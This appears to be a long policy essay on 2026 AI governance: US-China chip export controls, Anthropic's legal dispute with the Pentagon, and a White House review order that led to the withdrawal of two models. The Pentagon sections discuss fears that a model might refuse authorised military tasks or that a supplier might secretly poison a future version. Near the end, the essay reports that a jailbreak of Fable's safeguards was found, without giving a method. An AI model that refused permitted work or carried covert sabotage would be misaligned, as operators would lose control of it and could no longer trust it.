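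The model also treats a lead as fixed before the race starts. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would therefore slow them too. If so, a leader can be more cautious than the formula implies.

Trust is also missing. In the two-team race, the second team holds back partly because it knows how careful the leader is, but OpenAI has only Anthropic's word for the six weeks. Outside evaluators with real access could tell each developer how careful the other is, which makes Amodei's first step more important than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous when teams knew about capabilities, whereas these evaluators would report on precautions. Still, anyone with an employee's access would learn about both.

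The best evidence for the institutional view is that Anthropic wants a law to require a longer wait than it will take on alone. Concern about its own systems led the company to wait 14 days. It wants any rule requiring 60 to 90 days, which Amodei considers a sensible start, to bind its rivals too.

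## The United States, China and the trade in AI chips

In Amodei's plan, American developers can safely slow down only while they stay ahead of China. Since 2022 the US government has tried to preserve that lead with export controls, which are legal restrictions on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The most important controls cover the chips that developers need to train AI models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, has spent years trying to loosen the controls. China's government objects to them too, but it has turned away chips that the US was willing to sell.

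### Why chips give governments a hold over AI

Advanced chips are much harder to copy than research papers, and very few companies can make them. The chips contain billions of transistors, require some of the world's most sophisticated factories and depend on a scarce, fast kind of memory, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Training AI systems also takes enormous numbers of them. A government that can tell Nvidia where to sell can therefore limit what developers on other continents can build.

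The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman study how states turn networks that companies built for profit into instruments of national power. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) summarises one of their examples, the internet. So much of the world's information passed through American companies that the United States could watch other countries far better than they could watch it, an advantage Farrell and Newman call panoptic power. Chips offer what they call a chokepoint, the ability to cut a rival off from something it needs.

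Reis also draws on the political economist Susan Strange, who argued that on many issues markets had become the masters of governments. Her argument implies that Nvidia should usually get its way in Washington, while Farrell and Newman's implies that Washington should be able to use Nvidia against China even when this costs the company a great deal of money. Both have happened since 2022.

A chokepoint also loses its value if the rival finds another supplier. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two competing states that each try to increase their own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers and to reduce the other's. In the model, a state that faces a shortage invests in new capacity, which arrives only after a delay. Denying a country chips is therefore most effective before the new capacity arrives, and it gives the country a reason to build that capacity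 faster.

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths. Both governments then suspended their measures under a trade truce, which now runs to January 10, 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

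### From a ban to a 25 percent cut

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 to slow China's development of AI, especially for military use. Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers, so it designed chips that fell just below the performance limits. A year later the administration tightened the limits to cover those chips and extended the controls to foreign companies with headquarters in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which complied with the new limits.

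President Trump's administration was less consistent. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In between, it announced that it would not enforce a Biden rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In allowing the sales, Washington this time gave way to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and argued that bans only strengthened Chinese chipmakers.

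The United States loosened its export controls again in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much more capable than the H20 but not Nvidia's best chip. The terms came into force in January. Officials would judge each application separately instead of presuming they should refuse it. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026).

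The government would also take 25 percent, which gave it a financial interest in the trade it was restricting. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the arrangement routed the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through the United States so that Washington could collect the money as an import tariff. This was probably because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

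It is hard to know who persuaded Trump. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, but also Trump's October summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, when Washington badly wanted rare earths. Nvidia may have succeeded partly because its request fitted the truce.

### Approved in Washington, stuck in Hong Kong

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon lists all three among the companies it says support the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris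 McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the list had received more than 30 percent of the total.

Few of these chips arrived. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had started but were very few. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25. But Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

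China's AI companies were short of compute and wanted to buy the chips, Nvidia wanted to sell them, and Trump had agreed to the sale. But the Chinese government wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and it stopped the sale just by withholding customs approvals.

### Renting what they could not buy

Chinese companies could also rent compute. The October 2023 rules stopped them from buying the best chips through foreign subsidiaries, but did not clearly stop them from renting time on chips owned by others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes, and data centres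 there sold computing power to China.

Washington closed most of this route on November 19, 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a company based in China access to more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if the data centre later starts renting them out in this way. Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil need licences too, although buyers with American headquarters are exempt, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. American cloud companies can therefore keep building there while many local competitors wait for licences.

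The rule came out of a dispute within the US government. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. BIS now also maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited the rentals, although its earlier advice suggested they were allowed.

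As of early December, Washington still bans sales to China of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin, though Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced. Companies can still apply for licences to sell the H200, but Nvidia stopped shipping it in November without explaining why. Existing data centres have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

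### How Beijing handles its AI companies

China's government funds a much larger share of its country's AI industry than Washington does. It invests in AI firms and in 2024 set up a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Since 2023, it has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. Beijing has also disciplined large technology companies severely. In November 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before what would have been the largest listing in history.

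American practice differs less from China's than the usual contrast between a free market and a command economy implies. The US government decides which foreign customers Nvidia may supply, has negotiated a share of the proceeds, and buys AI for its armed forces. Personal access also matters. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was briefly away from the company in November, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Reis observes that official policy in both countries puts innovation ahead of governance.

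The United States and China differ most clearly in how companies can resist their governments. Nvidia lobbied openly for years against the policy of two presidents, and Congress published licensing records that embarrassed the administration. Chinese companies rarely oppose Beijing in public. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said Washington's new chip rental rule "sets everyone back in China", though Tencent had at least as much reason to complain about the chips in Hong Kong.

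### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers have less compute. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects China's total to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, according to the German report *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about that much a year earlier. About 23 percent of China's supply comes from abroad. The institute expected China to add the equivalent of another 1.3 million H100s in 2027, about half of it through remote access, so the new rule could affect the equivalent of up to 650,000 H100s. Several Chinese laboratories are reportedly lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more.

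Chinese companies' models are nevertheless close to the American ones, partly because restricted chips still reach China despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). In March, American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers full of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that he saw no evidence of smuggling, but he told the Senate on December 3 that he believed it was happening.

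Leaks of this size make the policy hard to judge. Critics can cite strong Chinese models as evidence that the controls failed, while supporters can reply that the developers used banned chips and that the controls would work if enforced. A recent study supports the supporters' argument. It examined leading Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If this is right, we can learn little from these models about how good China's own chips are.

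Huang's main argument is that bans create the competitors they are supposed to hold back. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has announced that its next one will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. That fits his prediction, although Huawei may not meet the new date. Amodei wrote in January that selling chips would itself strengthen China's industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has stressed a different control, on the machines that make chips. Controlling these machines is the most promising answer to Huang, because although a ban on chips creates demand for Chinese ones, Huawei can't meet that demand without factories that can make them.

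Beijing's refusal of the H200 also weakens Huang's argument. He assumed that Chinese companies would grow dependent on American chips if Washington let them buy them. Beijing evidently saw the same possibility and prevented it. Since the Chinese state is protecting Huawei's market anyway, American controls can't fully explain Huawei's progress.

The link to open-weight releases is weaker still. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of customers has a reason to publish its model and let others run it. But publishing also wins users and attention, which would appeal even to a Chinese company with plenty of chips.

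### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, but a large enough lead could frighten China into going beyond retaliation over metals and starting a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a rival who fears that powerful AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on everything indefinitely. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but a government that believed it was might start a war to prevent it. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to show that it would not use AI to destroy another country's sovereignty.

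A simple game illustrates the difficulty. State A is about to gain the advantage, and state B must decide whether to attack first. Each side loses c in a war. If B waits and A exploits its advantage, B loses more than c. B can't tell whether A is restrained and would gain nothing from exploiting B, or aggressive and would gain V.

Suppose A tries to prove its good intentions by accepting a loss m now, whatever it does later. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to c, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive A would accept up to c + V, because peace also gives it the chance to exploit B. The aggressive state would therefore accept any loss that the restrained one would, so B learns nothing about A's intentions.

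A penalty that A pays only if it breaks its promise works better. An aggressive A then gets V − m from breaking the promise and zero from keeping it, so it keeps the promise if m is at least V. But V might be the value of almost the whole world. A penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made vastly richer, and other countries might no longer be able to collect it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

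A state's intentions can also change with its leaders or its opportunities, which is called the type shift problem. China has seen such changes in US policy on chip exports. Washington stopped H20 sales and resumed them within three months, offered the H200, and then tightened the rules again while its departments fought over them. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that officials in Beijing "don't really know who they can talk to".

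Several of the paper's proposals are meant to make a promise harder to break. Congress could demand a greater say before any first strike. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, although nobody can yet guarantee that a model will follow them. In the most interesting proposal, the United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. A powerful enough United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as its original target.

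B may not need complete reassurance. It should attack only if the probability of exploitation, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the loss from war. If B would lose 100 from exploitation and 20 from war, it should wait as long as it thinks the probability of exploitation is below 20 percent. B might see even chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get there first, and that it would then abuse that advantage. The probability of exploitation would then be 12.5 percent, which is below the threshold. Patell and Guest think this kind of uncertainty is more realistic than the worst case, and it means that even modest measures could help.

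So far the two governments have mostly exchanged assurances. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rental rule took effect, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Patell and Guest would class such assurances as cheap talk, since an aggressive state could offer them just as easily, though regular meetings might prepare for firmer commitments.

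### When Nvidia got its way

Nvidia changed American policy twice, in July and December 2025. Both times the president liked its argument, and by December he also wanted to protect a truce with China. Nvidia failed when its opponents in the government could act without its supporters at the Commerce Department, and it had no way to counter Beijing's decisions.

A scandal weakened it further when Huang resigned in November over his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating over smuggling. Nvidia reinstated him the same month. On November 30, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use software that verifies the chips' location, as Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports. Nvidia had previously offered such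 software as an option and opposed a bill to make location checks compulsory. Huang's written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), includes the line "the U.S. government sets policy".

This is competition in the strict sense that the institutional view requires. Ordinary people had some influence over it through the US elections on November 3. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and analysts expect the new Congress to press for stricter controls when it meets in January. But nothing suggests that many people based their votes on chip policy, and Chinese users had no comparable way to influence it.

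The behaviour of AI systems did not affect any of these decisions. Governments would have competed just as hard over the chips if every model had done exactly what it was told, and perhaps harder, since an obedient model is worth more to its owner.

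## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the government wanted to use the company's AI system in ways the company would not permit. Anthropic lost much of its military business, and the dispute led to two federal rulings that are hard to reconcile. It also tested whether a company can limit what a state does with AI, more directly than the chip trade did, where Nvidia wanted to sell more chips than Washington would allow.

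### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

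The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial one. The military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

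In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every Pentagon AI services contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His main worry about surveillance was that AI allows forms of it that existing law was not written to address, so a programme could be lawful and still go much too far. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

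Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars its products from certain government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

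At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

This last order was the most dangerous for Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute, also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Just Security argued that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his legal authority, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported the wider ban.

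The formal designations followed on March 3 under two laws. The entire justification for at least one of them was a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before, after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had demanded a role in approving operational decisions, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive one determination dated March 3 until March 19.

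### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth threatened in a single meeting to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to designate the company a supply chain risk, both over the same refusal. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, so using it would have meant treating Claude as essential, while the designation required treating Anthropic's products as a danger to military systems.

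The threats work reasonably well together as bargaining tactics, because either would hurt Anthropic if it refused, but they imply conflicting beliefs about Claude. Someone who expects a company to sabotage its software has no reason to force the company to supply it. The Pentagon could have argued that depending on a supplier is most dangerous when the supplier is both essential and unreliable, but that would be a reason to find a second supplier, and Hegseth said he already had many.

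The government's later conduct was also inconsistent. On March 4, the day after the designations, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

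Lin described the Pentagon as negotiating with Anthropic and punishing it at the same time in early 2026. Michael took part in both. He was the Pentagon's negotiator, and he also wrote its risk assessment, though the department's own rules gave that job to a different official. By Pettit's test of consistency, the Pentagon was hardly a single agent in those weeks. The original demand looks more like the act of an institution than the punishment does, since the punishment depended much more on the tempers of a few men. Hegseth's January memo applied to every AI supplier, so the department's negotiators would have asked for the same clause whoever ran Anthropic.

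### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the orders before her. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

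| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin alone | Three judges, split 2–1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | A person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is open refusal enough? | No, the law is about covert sabotage | Yes, the supplier needs no malicious motive |
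| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Lack of notice | Unconstitutional | Justified by urgency |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but objected to what it did beyond that. The memo's main claim, that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, had no basis. Once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

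Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed from them because it had questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal. Hegseth had announced the punishment in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's public statements among the reasons to distrust it. Lin therefore found that the punishment was unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

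In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, they held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without malice, so the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude and builds restrictions into it. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task the military considered authorised. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and making operations fail.

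This is a serious argument, since a programmer's good intentions don't help a soldier whose software refuses an order. But the rule is broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, asks whether the Pentagon could now blacklist a logistics contractor for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. The evidence was also thin. The majority relied partly on past refusals by Claude that Anthropic had since fixed. In the incident the government stressed in California, a public health agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the military one.

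The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she was applying a different law. The difference in law can explain why they defined risk differently, but not why they disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found "no causal connection" between that speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, so it is hard to see how his motives for them could have differed.

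The courts also disagreed about urgency. The law that the D.C. Circuit applied normally requires advance notice to the supplier, with an exception for urgent national security interests. The majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days. Lin saw no urgency in the designation before her, because the Pentagon kept using Claude and controlled when it would install any new version.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush had nominated, dissented. She read the law more narrowly and wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that permits a blacklisting, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and that is how the Pentagon came to distrust it. A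 supplier that kept the same objections quiet would have seemed safer, though it would have been more dangerous, and the majority's rule gives companies a reason to keep quiet.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of AI. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

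Requests for the full court to take a case usually fail, but this one has a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while the rest of the government can use Claude.

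### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws, and commanders answer to both, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier sets its own terms, what the armed forces may do will depend partly on whose software they happened to buy. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which nobody would want a commander to do during a missile attack.

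Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. He told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who supplies the Department of War "besides weapons developers". The court record from the negotiations contains only the two limits. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policies. But someone who thinks that only the law should limit the armed forces would object even to a single phone call.

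Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. It claimed that a manufacturer knows which uses its product is unreliable for and may decline to supply it for them. Models like Claude sometimes depart from their makers' goals, and this is riskier when they act with little supervision. Declining to supply a model for such uses does not put Anthropic in command of the military, just as refusing to certify a bridge for tanks does not put an engineering firm in command of the army.

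This argument works much better for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but his larger objection was to what AI surveillance would make possible even if it worked well. That is a political judgement, and the Pentagon can fairly ask why a company should make it. The best reply is that Anthropic made it only for itself. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, and Congress could still permit or forbid the surveillance. Democratic control gives a government a strong case for buying what it wants from any willing seller, but a much weaker case for punishing a company that refuses to sell, unless only that company can supply what the country needs.

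The behaviour of AI systems also mattered, mostly because both sides feared it. Anthropic feared that Claude would make mistakes with lethal force, and the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to help. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court hearing in May. An equally capable model that always did what its users asked would have removed Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons and much of the basis for the majority's reasoning. It would not have settled the dispute over surveillance, and might have made Amodei more worried about it.

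### Rivals willing to sell

Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had other suppliers. On February 27, within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that day, which soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the agreement badly weakened Anthropic's position. When a rival will supply a similar model, one company's refusal sends the contract to the rival but might not limit what the military can do.

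The race between developers works similarly. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had to negotiate or blacklist all three companies. Anthropic could not force that choice alone, and the court record contains no evidence that either of the others offered to join it.

According to Irpan's *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, and Microsoft filed one as a company. Trade associations of government contractors also objected, because their members feared the same treatment. These companies could accept losing a contract over its terms, but not the risk of being publicly blacklisted without notice.

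The other suppliers could not fully replace Anthropic, however. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, and the government still wanted Mythos. In May, Michael told CNBC that the model was "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic had bargaining power because its product was better for some purposes, and it would lose that power when a rival caught up.

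### What each side gained and lost

The $200 million agreement equalled only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the designation threatened much larger losses from other customers. Before Lin stepped in, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

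Most of this did not happen, largely because Judge Lin's order of March 26 restored the situation before February 27 and stopped the ban from spreading through the economy. Anthropic kept growing, and on November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price. Private customers and investors had made the Pentagon's money unimportant. But without the courts, the government might have driven those customers and investors away too, and it had other powers over Anthropic, as its separate June order on the company's models showed.

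The Pentagon won the right to exclude a supplier for insisting on its own limits, and other AI companies have presumably noticed. Contractors may now have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. But at least for what Michael calls "war activities", the department has given up a model that its own secretary praised, and it never obtained the permission it had demanded. Anthropic still has its two limits, but they no longer restrain the Pentagon much, since it can ask its other suppliers to allow "all lawful uses".

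## The US order to withdraw two AI models, and the White House Accord

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the White House was trying to influence who else could use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic had released Mythos in April to 12 technology and financial companies that run critical American systems, and then, after consulting the security agencies, to about 40 more software companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic started with so few companies because Mythos can combine the software flaws it finds into a working attack, and Anthropic wanted these companies to fix the flaws before hackers found them.

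That spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to anyone else. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials worried that the model might reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic might not have enough compute to serve both the government and more customers. The government had the second worry more as a customer than as a regulator.

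The White House had no legal power to block a model's release and had set no threshold for when it would want to do so. Anthropic could have ignored the request, but its relations with the administration were already poor. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, denied any links to China. But officials trusted Anthropic less afterwards, and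 by early June the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls.

### A voluntary review before release

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a more regular role in reviewing AI. He had planned to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes.

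The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to devise classified tests of how well models can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). They also had to design a framework for reviewing such models, due by August 1 according to Latham & Watkins (2026). A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release, and could agree with officials on which "trusted partners" would get it early.

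All of this was voluntary. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in the order authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the arrangements behind it, which gave this administration its first direct role in testing frontier models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models anyway. It did so under export law rather than the new order, so the two actions did not formally conflict, but a developer who had read the fact sheet could reasonably have been surprised.

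### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Fable was the version for the general public, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government did not object.

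Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable that week and found what they believed was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

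At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, and the NSA had wanted controls since before the launch. Much of the press coverage therefore oversimplified when it blamed this call for everything that followed.

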